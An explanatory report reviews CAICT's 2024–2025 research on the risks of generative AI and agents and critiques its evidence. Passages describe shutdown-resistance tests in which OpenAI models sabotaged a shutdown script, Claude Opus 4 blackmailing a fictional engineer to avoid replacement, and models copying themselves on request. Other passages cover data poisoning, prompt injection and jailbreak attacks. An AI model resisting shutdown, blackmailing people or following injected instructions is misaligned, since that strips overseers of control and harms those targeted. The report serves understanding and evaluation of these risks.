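# CAICT's research on the security of generative AI and AI agents, 2024 to 2025

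## What is CAICT, and which of its reports cover generative AI and agents?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute in Beijing under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees manufacturing, telecoms and software. CAICT studies technology markets, tests products, helps draft technical standards and advises companies. In 2024 and 2025 it worked, alone or with companies, on a series of reports about the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or video) and agents (generative models set up to carry out tasks with limited supervision).

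These reports are research and advice, and are not binding. Government departments issue the binding rules on generative AI, such as the Interim Measures for generative AI services. By November 2024, companies had completed the official filing for 252 generative AI products and registered another 57, according to CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), the "Artificial Intelligence Risk Governance Report (2024)" or 2024 Risk Report. CAICT's tone is more tentative than that of regulations. At the end of the foreword to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the "Artificial Intelligence Safety/Security Governance Research Report (2025)" or 2025 Governance Report, the drafters acknowledge that their understanding is incomplete and ask for corrections.

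The advice still carries some weight because CAICT also helps develop standards. It led work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026) lists that project among the 2025 priorities of MIIT's AI standards committee, along with two projects on agents, one on their basic technical abilities and one on agent services. A recommendation in a CAICT report may therefore later become a requirement in a standard. Standards are not law either, but customers can ask whether a supplier meets them.

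CAICT does much of its practical work on AI through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). It began to set up a safety governance committee there in December 2023, and in April 2024 it launched the AI Safety Benchmark, a test programme for large models, through the alliance. In December 2024 it issued safety commitments for companies to sign, also through AIIA. The two organisations' work is hard to separate. The 2025 Governance Report credits the benchmark to the alliance on one page and, on another, to CAICT working through the alliance with some thirty partners.

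Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, covered a slide version of the 2025 Governance Report in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. He lists its four authors' affiliations as CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. These affiliations suggest that officials had some part in the text, but they don't make it government policy.

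In the foreword to the full report, CAICT also thanks companies for guidance and support, including Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile, China Unicom and the Postal Savings Bank. The report presents several of the same companies as examples of good practice. For instance, CAICT writes that the bank's two-way filter greatly reduced the risk of improper output, but gives no figure. Such passages are good evidence of what Chinese companies say they do, but weaker evidence that it works.

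### Large models, agents, guardrails and *anquan*

"Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for large language models and for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. English titles often use "foundation model" instead. A language model learns statistical patterns from a large body of text, then generates an answer piece by piece, choosing each one by probability. Its size is usually given in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. In the 2025 Governance Report, CAICT describes how language models work as pattern-mining rather than real understanding, and gives this as a reason hallucination (output that contradicts the facts or the material the model was given) is so hard to eliminate.

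A model on its own only produces output. CAICT's *人工智能发展报告(2024 年)* (2024), the "AI Development Report (2024)", describes it as having "a brain but no hands". An agent (智能体) combines a model with planning, tools and memory. If someone asks an agent to plan a trip, one of the uses that CAICT mentions for general-purpose agents, the model first works out what the person wants. It then plans by splitting the job into steps, such as finding trains, comparing hotels and drawing up an itinerary. For each step it calls a tool, which may be a search engine, a database, a smaller specialised model or a booking service. The results go into memory, where some systems also keep lessons from earlier jobs. After every tool call the model checks the result and decides what to do next, until it judges the job finished.

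An agent's model picks the steps while it runs, whereas people fix the steps of ordinary workflow software in advance. CAICT presents this flexibility as the main advantage of agents over fixed workflows. It also means that an agent can act on a bad decision by the model before anyone has looked at it.

CAICT's early evidence that agent workflows improve a model's performance is thin. The AI Development Report cites results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where GPT-3.5 got 48.0% right and GPT-4 got 67.0%, both without worked examples. CAICT writes that GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 when it is put in an agent workflow that divides the task and goes over it several times, but gives no score for this claim and no source for the comparison. CAICT's 2025 industry survey cites products instead, which it sorts into agents for research (OpenAI's Deep Research), writing code (Cursor) and general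 tasks (Manus).

A guardrail (安全护栏) is a filter or check outside the model. The 2024 Risk Report uses the term for a content filter that reviews what goes into a model and what comes out, and catches false or harmful material. The 2025 Governance Report uses it more broadly, for three layers of protection. The first and simplest is a keyword filter, the second checks meaning to catch requests that hide a harmful purpose behind harmless words, and the third limits what an agent may do. CAICT's example of the third layer is Watch Mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The agent pauses if the user leaves the session while it is working in their email or online bank. It also needs the user's confirmation before key actions that change something in the outside world.

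*Anquan* (安全) is the hardest word for translators because it means both "safety", the absence of accidental harm, and "security", protection against people who intend harm. When the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English readers could see from the new name that its programme had changed. A literal Chinese translation hides the change, because both names become 人工智能安全研究所. CAICT therefore prints both names in English and explains the change as a move from broad risks to practical application. The American institute's change of name was easier to translate because it dropped "safety" altogether and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

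A translator working from Chinese into English has to choose between "AI security governance", which sounds like the subject of a report about hackers, and "AI safety governance", which suggests systems that go wrong by themselves. The 2025 Governance Report covers both in a single chapter. Its cases include Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, which by default left a network port open without requiring a login, and an experiment in which models sabotaged the script that was supposed to shut them down. Ding's newsletter uses "Safety/Security" in its title, which is clumsy but accurate. CAICT seems to have the same problem, since the web address of its page for the company commitments contains both English words.

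### The reports

Six reports matter here. In order of date:

- 2024: the "Foundation Model Safety Research Report (2024)", or 2024 Foundation Model Report. Alibaba Cloud, CAICT and over thirty other organisations wrote it together, so its views are not CAICT's alone. Its title subject is the large model, not the agent.
- December 2024: the 2024 Risk Report. CAICT's AI institute wrote it for organisations that supply AI technology and applications. Agents barely figure. They appear in a sentence about how breakthroughs in agents and robotics make it harder for safety governance to keep up, which CAICT uses as an argument for self-regulation by industry.
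- December 2024: the AI Development Report (2024), a general survey that CAICT wrote for the industry. About a page deals with agents, in the chapter on applications, where they are a way to get more useful work out of large models. The chapter on safety leaves them out.
- July 2025: a report on device agents, that is, agents that run on phones and similar hardware. It is the only one of the six with agents as its whole subject.
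- January 2026: the 2025 Governance Report. CAICT wrote it for industry, as a practical framework for companies that develop, deploy or use AI. It has no chapter on agents. The material on them is spread over passages on software flaws, management, guardrails, identity checks and the rights of other companies whose apps an agent uses.
- January 2026: the "AI Industry Development Research Report (2025)", CAICT's next general survey, again for industry. It has a section of about five pages on agents, with a table of ten development tools from American and Chinese companies.

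The 2025 Governance Report is number 202510. The last two digits must be a running count rather than the month, because the industry survey from the same month is number 202516. The Governance Report has a second title on its cover, "AI Safety Governance Blue Book". CAICT used to call this kind of publication a white paper, but had switched to "blue book" by the end of 2024.

Both of CAICT's general surveys devote much more space to what agents can do than to what can go wrong with them. The safety chapter of the 2025 survey describes one attack on an agent, a March 2025 prompt attack on Manus that exposed its hidden instructions, the configuration of its tools and the way it runs tasks. The chapter also covers experiments in which models copied themselves or resisted being shut down. These are relevant to agents too, but CAICT lists them as risks of models, so a search for the word "agent"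 would miss them. Such a search would also miss relevant risks in the 2025 Governance Report, which divides risks into those in the AI system itself and those that arise from its use. Agents fall into both categories.

English-language readers will probably read the Governance Report in Ding's translation, which is of the slide version. Some of the slides' contents are also in the full text, such as the finding that every language model in CAICT's tests hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Other examples are only in the slides, including JailbreakRadar, a working paper by researchers at a German cybersecurity centre, and KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool that, according to the slides, people could install on a Linux system in under five minutes. The slides also include a story about a game in February 2025 in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made a series of illegal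 moves and won.

Ding doubts some of this. He thinks the slides say "Chinese chess" where they should say ordinary chess, and he quotes an analysis that found KawaiiGPT technically underwhelming. Neither example can be used to criticize the full report or cited from it. Below, "the CAICT report" means the full text unless the slides are named.

China Telecom, the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security and others produced a September 2025 white paper on agent security. It is not a CAICT publication, so it does not belong on the list.

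## What dangers did CAICT see in generative models?

The 2024 Risk Report sorts the dangers of AI by where they start. Endogenous risk (内生安全) lies in the system's own data, algorithm and model, software or infrastructure. Derivative risk (衍生安全) arises when people use the system, and CAICT divides it by whether it harms individuals and organisations, state and society, or humanity as a whole.

Data is an endogenous risk because training data can contain harmful text, careless labelling or private information. CAICT's example is the social network X, which stated in its privacy policy in November 2024 that partners might use its users' information to train AI models. For algorithms and models, CAICT describes two problems but gives no case of either. The first is that models have so many parameters that even experts struggle to explain how they reach their output, which makes it hard to decide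 who is to blame for damage. The second is that attackers can trick a model into harmful output or steal its parameters. For software and infrastructure together, CAICT gives one example, the security flaws disclosed in October 2024 in four open-source projects, ChuanhuChatGPT, Lunary, LocalAI and DJL. Some of the flaws could let an attacker steal information or run code remotely. CAICT calls the four projects models, but they are tools for building, running or managing models.

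CAICT illustrates the derivative risks to individuals and organisations with a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong in February 2024 that involved HK$200 million. For state and society, it warns of disinformation and lost jobs, and cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will affect 40% of jobs in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. For humanity, it mentions the energy that training consumes and the possible misuse of models to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It gives OpenAI's o1 model as an example of the weapons risk.

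Bias and leaks of private data appear in both the endogenous and derivative categories. A derivative harm also doesn't need an endogenous flaw. The Hong Kong fraudsters presumably had deepfake software that did what they wanted, so a more reliable model would not have stopped them. Some of the examples are stronger evidence of harm than others. The fraud happened, but X's policy only makes misuse of data possible, and the IMF's figures are for jobs that AI will affect, not jobs that will disappear.

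### From poisoned data to harmful output

Training data is the clearest case of an endogenous flaw that can become a derivative harm. For example, someone might plant false claims about a medicine on websites that a developer later collects. The 2024 Foundation Model Report, which CAICT co-wrote, calls this data poisoning, meaning that an attacker adds malicious samples to the training data or alters existing data. In the 2025 Governance Report, CAICT says that the model fixes such material in place and amplifies it during training. At this stage the false claims are a flaw in the model but have not yet harmed anyone.

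A health company then builds a chatbot on the model without knowing what data the developer trained it on. CAICT admits that such a company can only add a guardrail or its own store of facts afterwards, which does not effectively prevent endogenous risk. If the chatbot repeats the false claim and a patient acts on it, the harm is derivative. Tracing the answer back to the planted web pages is difficult, because nobody can easily measure how much each of the model's hundreds of billions of parameters contributed to it. If people post the chatbot's answers online, another developer may collect them to train another model.

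The health company can't easily test for poisoning either. The Foundation Model Report describes two methods. One compares suspect data with normal data, which requires access to the data. The other compares how the model trains on each and how its artificial neurons respond, which requires access to the model's internals and the developer's help.

Data can also become polluted without an attacker. CAICT's main example in the 2025 Governance Report is that 46.6% of the GPT series' Chinese vocabulary is polluted, and that this pollution has carried over to GPT-5. The number is correct, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured something narrower in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*.

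A language model reads text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Software builds this vocabulary from a large sample of text by repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. A long phrase therefore gets its own token only if it is very common in the sample. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University, examined the tokens of more than two Chinese characters in the vocabulary that OpenAI has used since GPT-4o. Their panel of experts classed 773 of these tokens, or 46.6%, as polluted. Of these, 459 related to online gambling and 219 to pornography. The rest included phrases such as "watch online" and "free video", which are more useless than harmful.

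So the figure covers only long Chinese tokens, not the whole Chinese vocabulary. It also does not apply to the whole GPT series, since the older vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no polluted long tokens. CAICT is right about GPT-5, which uses the same vocabulary as GPT-4o according to a footnote in the paper.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the polluted share of the training data separately from the 46.6% figure, which does not measure it. Common tokens tend to get low numbers in a vocabulary, so a token's number is a rough guide to how often it occurred. On mC4, a public data set, their method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while the true share was 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into another public data set at that rate, her name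 got nearly the same token number as in OpenAI's vocabulary. They can't verify the GPT-4o estimate, though, because OpenAI has not published its data.

The pollution looks like spam rather than a deliberate attempt to damage language models. On one news site in the mC4 dataset, a gambling phrase appeared 67 times, at the beginning and end of otherwise normal text, probably to attract gamblers.

Zhang and colleagues also measured a milder effect than the illegal and harmful output CAICT warns of in the same passage. GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of polluted ones, and it could repeat 96.0% of the normal tokens and 54.2% of the polluted ones. When it failed, it tended to produce nonsense or other polluted phrases.

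CAICT leaves out a comparison that favours Chinese developers. The polluted share of long Chinese tokens was 1.00% for Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.17% for DeepSeek's. A specially trained model labelled those vocabularies, whereas people labelled OpenAI's, so the results aren't fully comparable. Still, OpenAI's vocabulary had 773 polluted tokens, compared with 48 in Qwen's and 17 in DeepSeek's, and the difference in labelling is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

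### The 2024 Foundation Model Report's framework

Alibaba Cloud, CAICT and their partners treated the same dangers as engineering problems. They split the subject into securing the large model itself (大模型自身安全) and using large models for security work (大模型赋能安全), such as spotting phishing emails or sorting sensitive data.

CAICT divides a generative AI system into training data, the model, the platform it runs on and the application people use. Across these components, it lists sixteen "important" risks, meaning ones that are both likely and damaging. These include data poisoning, hallucination and malicious users. Surprisingly, CAICT ranks insufficient testing as only a "general" risk, and it doesn't give the estimates behind its ranking.

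Their framework for dealing with these risks has four parts, which run from the general to the specific:

- **Security goals.** There is one for each component: trustworthy training data, a reliable model, a stable platform and a controllable application.
- **Security attributes.** These are thirteen properties, which the authors based on international and Chinese standards. Robustness, for example, means that the model keeps up its performance in any situation. Controllability means that a human or another outside party can intervene.
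- **Protected objects.** These are the system, data, users and behaviour. "Users" can be software or devices as well as people, and "behaviour" includes the calls that the model's system makes to other systems.
- **Security measures.** There are sixteen, from lawful data collection to watermarks and privacy policies.

Poisoned data, for instance, threatens the goal of trustworthy training data and the attribute of authenticity, meaning that the data reflects the world as it is. The protected object is the data, and the measure is an inspection of the data set before training. This classification works well as a checklist but is less useful to a company that has to choose between measures, because it rarely gives their effectiveness or cost.

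They treat hallucination as a new risk introduced by large models, and bias and data leaks as older problems that large models made worse. They suggest four remedies. A model can look facts up in an outside source while it answers or afterwards (retrieval-augmented generation). Developers can train it further on correct answers, or show it examples with the reasoning written out so that it sets out its own reasoning too. They can also have people rank its answers and train it to produce the kind they prefer, although the researchers warn that a model may learn to win good ratings by deception.

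In the 2025 Governance Report, CAICT argues more pessimistically that breakthroughs in creative tasks, which it says include mathematics and coding, often come with a fall in factual accuracy. CAICT found hallucination in every model it tested, but the report gives no results over time that would show this trade-off. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 hallucinated less than its GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The rates were 44% for o1 and 61% for GPT-4o, according to the o1 system card, the safety report published with the model (OpenAI, 2024). One model can't refute a claim about what often happens, but CAICT needed more evidence than it gave.

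Alibaba Cloud, CAICT and their partners also count prompt injection among the new risks. A model receives both its instructions and the text it works on as words, so an attacker can hide an instruction in the text, and the model may follow it as if its user had given it. The Foundation Model Report recommends that developers restate the original task, tell the model to ignore everything else, and train it on examples of attacks. They can also put the task after the user's text instead of before it, or mark the text off with special symbols. These steps make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't fully separate instructions from text, and an attacker who guesses the layout can write an instruction that gets past it.

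### Attackers, defenders and open-source models

The Foundation Model Report also warns in its foreword that large models bring cyberattacks within reach of ordinary people (网络攻击平民化). Models can write malware automatically and make deepfakes, and the report says existing defences can't reliably detect these new attacks.

They hoped that defenders would gain from the same abilities, but in 2024 the defensive uses were at very different stages. They rated models' maturity at L3 for compiling information about threats, where companies already sold products, and at L2 for reviewing code. Finding unknown software flaws was only at L1, the stage of early research, partly because of false alarms. That last rating was soon out of date. CAICT's 2025 Governance Report describes a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which the winning system took an average of 45 minutes to find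 and repair a flaw.

CAICT nevertheless argues in 2025 that attackers have a growing advantage over defenders. Anyone can now attempt a jailbreak, which means using ordinary language to get a model to break its own rules, while specialists automate their attacks. Defenders have to protect the data, the model and the development process separately, which CAICT compares to going from one wall to many pieces of a puzzle.

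This is a plausible account of why defence is hard, but CAICT doesn't measure the gap or show that it is growing. The closest it comes is in the 2024 Risk Report, which quotes Qi-Anxin, a Chinese security company, as saying that AI-based deepfake fraud rose by 3,000% in 2023 and phishing emails by 1,000%. Qi-Anxin sells security products, and the percentages mean little without the starting numbers. OpenAI, meanwhile, found that o1 resisted known jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o did. Attackers will find new ones, but the result is a reason to doubt that the gap must widen with each new model.

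CAICT's concern about open-source models is partly about the same balance. Open release makes AI cheaper to obtain and use, for attackers as well as everyone else. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests or close an account, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the model. CAICT therefore says that simple back-end safeguards don't suit open-source models. It had also said in 2024 that governments can write rules for these models fairly easily but will struggle to enforce them, because the models circulate worldwide.

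The argument is sound, but the evidence is again thin, as CAICT gives no case in which someone misused an open model. The example that follows, the open network port in Ollama, is about a program's default settings and could have affected a harmless model just as easily. CAICT stresses that the developers did not intend misuse, and it doesn't call for limits on open release.

### Emotional dependence, bias and false content

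The 2025 Governance Report discusses ordinary users more than its predecessor did. CAICT now sorts social harms by whether they affect individuals, particular groups or society. It no longer includes "humanity" as a level in this part of the analysis, and it mentions biological and chemical weapons only briefly elsewhere.

For individuals, the new danger is emotional dependence. According to CAICT, chatbots detect people's emotional needs and keep them talking, so that some users withdraw from real relationships or even accept harmful values. It cites an August 2025 lawsuit in which an American couple accused ChatGPT of encouraging their 16-year-old son, who had depression, to take his own life. The accusation alone doesn't prove that this happened, and one case can't show how common dependence is. CAICT also cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards can fail in deep conversations.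 This is better evidence, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

The danger for groups is that a system trained on past decisions will apply old prejudices automatically. CAICT cites a class action against Workday, an American maker of personnel software, over claims that its hiring tool rejected applicants over 40 within seconds, hundreds of times. This is also only an allegation, and CAICT doesn't say whether the tool used a generative model, so the case is weak evidence about chatbots or image generators.

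False content is the main danger for society. CAICT cites figures from Toutiao, a Chinese news app, which said that in 2024 it blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content and penalised more than 7.81 million near-identical posts. CAICT concludes that AI pollution has gone from deceiving individuals to being able to systematically disrupt how people understand the world online. The figures aren't enough to support that conclusion, because they come from the platform itself, they depend on how hard it looked, and the larger one isn't necessarily about AI. They also don't measure how much false content Toutiao missed or how many people believed it, and the harm depends on both.

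### The claim about o1

CAICT's most serious example of misuse is in the 2024 Risk Report. CAICT writes that OpenAI admitted in September 2024 that o1 carried the highest level of risk on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For this, CAICT cites C114, a Chinese telecoms news site, rather than OpenAI.

The claim is wrong. OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk, and it rated o1 medium for CBRN in its system card. The versions it released in September 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini, had the same rating. OpenAI's rules at the time also allowed it to release a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so releasing a model at the highest level would have broken them. CAICT itself describes this restriction in the 2025 Governance Report.

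The mistake probably began with a press report. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) called "medium risk" the highest level OpenAI had ever given its technology. A careless translation or summary could easily turn "the highest so far" into "the highest level". Other coverage gave the right rating, including The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*.

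OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk because it concluded that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It did not think o1 would enable non-experts to create one, because they would lack the hands-on laboratory skills. When biologists compared o1's answers, before safety training, with those of human experts, they judged o1's more accurate 75% of the time. But every model tested scored below the median expert at fixing mistakes in laboratory procedures.

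OpenAI was arguably too confident. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions the evidence that o1-preview couldn't help novices in the laboratory. OpenAI was still developing a hands-on test of this when it released the model. The dispute was about whether o1-preview should be rated medium or high, neither of which is the top of the scale. A high rating would have required OpenAI to delay the release until extra safeguards had lowered the risk, for example by removing CBRN material from the training data.

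CAICT's underlying worry has since gained support. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as "high" in biology and chemistry, one step below critical, because it might "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

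## How do the reports describe autonomy and unpredictable behaviour?

In 2024, CAICT was mostly concerned with how people would use models. The 2024 Risk Report mentions agents only to say that they are developing faster than governance. In the AI Development Report from the same month, CAICT warns of "uncontrollable" risks to humanity, but its examples are again energy use and weapons of mass destruction, which people would still have to build.

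By January 2026, CAICT was also worried about what a model might do without being asked. The 2025 Governance Report says that agents link perception, decision and action, and so turn models from "language generators" into "task executors". Nobody knows exactly where a model's abilities end. CAICT says the resulting problems now include poor independent judgement, failed value alignment (the model doesn't act on the values its developers intended) and even loss of control. It concludes that static defences, which rely on fixed standards or on repairs after the event, no longer work.

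CAICT also uses "uncertainty" to mean that AI applications haven't settled into a fixed form, so a developer can't easily tell what its safety policy has to cover. CAICT says the spread of agents makes this worse. One customer may connect a model to a calendar and another to a payment system. This would be a problem even if the model always followed instructions, and a developer can reduce it by asking customers what they are building. The rest of this section covers the harder kind of uncertainty, where the model itself does something unexpected.

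### How much agents do by themselves

CAICT's 2025 industry survey has the fullest account of what agents can do, and its tone is enthusiastic. An agent is supposed to notice what is needed and do it without waiting for a command, which CAICT calls a move from "passive response" to "active service". Developers have begun to build these abilities into the models themselves. CAICT's examples are GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that combines reasoning, coding and agent functions, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, which runs four agents in parallel on a hard task.

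According to CAICT, training is also moving from an "era of human data", in which models learned from text and labels that people had prepared, to an "era of experience", in which they try things in an environment and learn from the results. CAICT writes that models trained this way may even find solutions that go beyond their original training data. It names several frameworks for agents that improve themselves, including AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms, and adds that such agents need long-term memory.

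The technology chapter describes all of this as progress. The safety chapter doesn't return to it, which is an unfortunate omission, because a system that keeps learning after its release is no longer quite the one that was tested, and earlier safety tests can't show a bad lesson that an agent stores later.

CAICT's measurements show more limited abilities than its prose suggests. On its Fangsheng (方升) benchmark, a general test of ability, agents completed more complex tasks than models alone. But when CAICT compared how good models are at various things with how fast they are improving, it found that planning and decision-making were improving quickly from a low level, and that autonomous learning was weak. At the end of 2025, the term "task executor" was therefore partly a prediction of what agents would be able to do.

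### The four levels in finance

The closest thing to a measure of autonomy in the 2025 Governance Report is a financial industry scheme with four levels, L1 to L4, based on how people and the system share the work. The scheme combines each level of autonomy with the risk of the use. According to CAICT, that risk depends on whether the use involves customers' money, whether it involves the institution's own money, and how much it could disturb the market. The scheme comes from a report on the compliant use of large models in finance, which CAICT's AI institute wrote with a committee of the National Internet Finance Association of China.

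Two uses on CAICT's list, marketing copy and investment, show why two dimensions are better than one. A model that drafts an advertisement moves no money, and an employee can correct a bad draft before the public sees it. By CAICT's three factors this should be a low-risk use, so a bank could reasonably let the model do most of the work. A model that invests can lose customers' money within minutes, and if many institutions use similar models, they may all sell at once. The same degree of autonomy would be much harder to justify for investment, even if both systems ran on the same model.

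That only illustrates the logic, though, because CAICT doesn't define the four levels in the Governance Report, assign uses to risk classes, or say which combinations a bank should avoid. Some uses on its list are hard to classify without that information. Code generation, for instance, doesn't affect anyone's money until the code runs in a payment system.

The scheme has one real strength. It grades how much people leave to the system, which a company can change tomorrow without touching the model. The coal industry does something similar in a cruder form. In automated mine scheduling, CAICT reports, the model has to give its confidence and its main reasons, and a separate library of safety rules then checks the decision. (In the industry survey, CAICT praises a mine scheduling platform for moving from assisting decisions to making them, and doesn't mention such a check.)

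But a bank that assigns a system to L2 assumes the system will stay within that level. CAICT gives a reason to doubt this elsewhere in the same report.

### Does emergence make behaviour uncontrollable?

CAICT attributes unpredictable behaviour to emergence (涌现), the appearance in large models of abilities that smaller ones lack. It says these abilities appear once a model has tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and include complex reasoning, applying knowledge from one field in another, and keeping a long conversation coherent. CAICT argues that because nobody fully understands the mechanism, theory can't predict which abilities will appear next, and training can't set precise limits on them. It concludes that emergence "easily" leads to uncontrollable behaviour.

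A year earlier, CAICT's AI Development Report had described emergence favourably, presenting "human-like" emergent abilities as the mark of a new paradigm. It also praised the fact that developers can shape a model's abilities through further training. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since training may reliably add one skill without ruling out others, but CAICT doesn't explain why its emphasis changed.

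The argument holds only if abilities really appear suddenly, nobody can predict them, and an unexpected ability leads to unwanted behaviour. CAICT cites no source for any of these claims, and researchers have disputed the first two for years.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) popularised the idea in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, they found that models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers.

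Their point is easy to see with a little arithmetic. Suppose an answer consists of *n* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and errors are independent. If only a completely correct answer counts, the expected score is *p* to the power of *n*. For a ten-token answer:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
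| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The left column may rise steadily as models grow, while the right column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the jump in the GPT-3 models' scores largely disappeared.

This criticism weakens CAICT's argument less than it might seem, because an agent's task is often all or nothing too. If an agent has to get twenty steps right to break into a server, completing only some of them doesn't help the attacker, so the right-hand column is the one that matters. The criticism does undermine the claim that nobody could have predicted the ability, because anyone who had measured the individual steps would have seen it coming.

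Later evidence is mixed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until the model's training error falls below a threshold. This held even with smoother marking, so not every jump is an artefact. But in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed that extra training on a task can reveal in a small model what a larger one will be able to do. Their method worked for models trained with up to about four times as much computing power. This gives only limited foresight, because the next model may use ten times as much.

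CAICT's own surveys also give reason to doubt the link to the number of parameters. In 2024 CAICT reported that MiniCPM, a Chinese model with 2.4 billion parameters, performed as well as the far larger GPT-3. In the same month as the Governance Report, CAICT wrote that greater scale was unlikely to bring a qualitative change in the short term, because three Chinese models with around a trillion parameters had produced no breakthrough comparable to OpenAI's o1. If the number of parameters doesn't reliably predict performance, a threshold of tens of billions isn't a useful warning sign. How a developer trains a model seems to matter at least as much as its size.

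The last step in the argument, from ability to behaviour, is the weakest. Even without a theory of emergence, it is clear that any model that can write a polite email can write a threatening one, but this doesn't explain when it will do so. CAICT then turns to experiments, which are better evidence than the argument.

### Models that copied themselves when told to

Experiments on self-replication appear only in the industry survey. CAICT writes that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B have shown that they can "actively" generate copies of themselves, and that a team at Fudan University in Shanghai found this ability in 11 of 32 models.

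Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported the original study of the two models in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. They connected each model to software that let it use a computer, told it to make a copy of itself, and left it alone. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. The models had to work around missing files and other obstacles, so the results were impressive for late 2024.

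The word "actively" is misleading, however, because the researchers had asked for the copies. The experiment shows that a model could help someone who wants to spread it, but not that it would start copying itself while doing another task.

### The shutdown tests

The shutdown experiment is more worrying in this respect because nobody asked for the behaviour. CAICT reports that Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found a clear tendency to refuse shutdown in OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and Codex-mini. CAICT says that even when explicitly told to allow shutdown, the models got around or sabotaged the shutdown script "in a large number of tests", and that o3 did so in 7 of 100 tests.

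Palisade described the design in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). A model had to solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer where it could run commands, asking for the next problem each time. Partway through, it received a message that the computer would shut down if it asked for another. In the main version, Palisade also instructed the model to allow the shutdown. Palisade then checked whether the shutdown script had run or the model had interfered with it and carried on with the problems.

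The seven cases for o3 came from only 100 tests, so the result is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 14%, if that rate was constant. The three models also differed more than CAICT's sentence suggests, with 12 cases for Codex-mini and only one for o4-mini. CAICT leaves out that the models Palisade tested from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied when they had the instruction, and that interference became more common without it. The second omission matters in practice because most people who set up an agent don't think to write such an instruction.

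Palisade suspected that training was responsible. Developers reward reasoning models for solving maths and coding problems, and this may reward getting around obstacles more than following instructions. This explanation does not require the models to have a wish to survive.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested a related explanation. The models had in effect been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers added that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting.

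But Palisade's larger follow-up, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), suggests that one unclear sentence doesn't explain all of the resistance. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, the wording of the instructions strongly affected the results, yet some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to. Oddly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where a company would normally put its standing rules.

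CAICT's example is real, but the number it chose to represent it is a poor one, because one model's rate under one wording is a weak guide to how the next model will behave. For a company that runs agents, the agent's motive is secondary. An off switch is unreliable if it works only when the operator finds the right words, and the obvious remedy is to put it where the agent can't reach it.

### The blackmail scenario

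As its next example, CAICT writes that in as many as 84% of cases, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to stop testers from shutting it down. It cites an article in Campus Technology, an American magazine about technology in education, rather than Anthropic's own report. The CAICT survey repeats the 84% figure.

Anthropic published the result in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Its testers had the model play an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails from which it could learn that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even though the emails said that its replacement would share its values.

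The model therefore blackmailed an invented engineer, not the testers, as CAICT says. More importantly, Anthropic had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Anthropic found that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred acceptable ones, such as emailing a plea to the people who would decide. The 84% figure is the rate of blackmail in one scenario that Anthropic built to provoke it, not the chance that Claude will threaten someone when a company switches it off.

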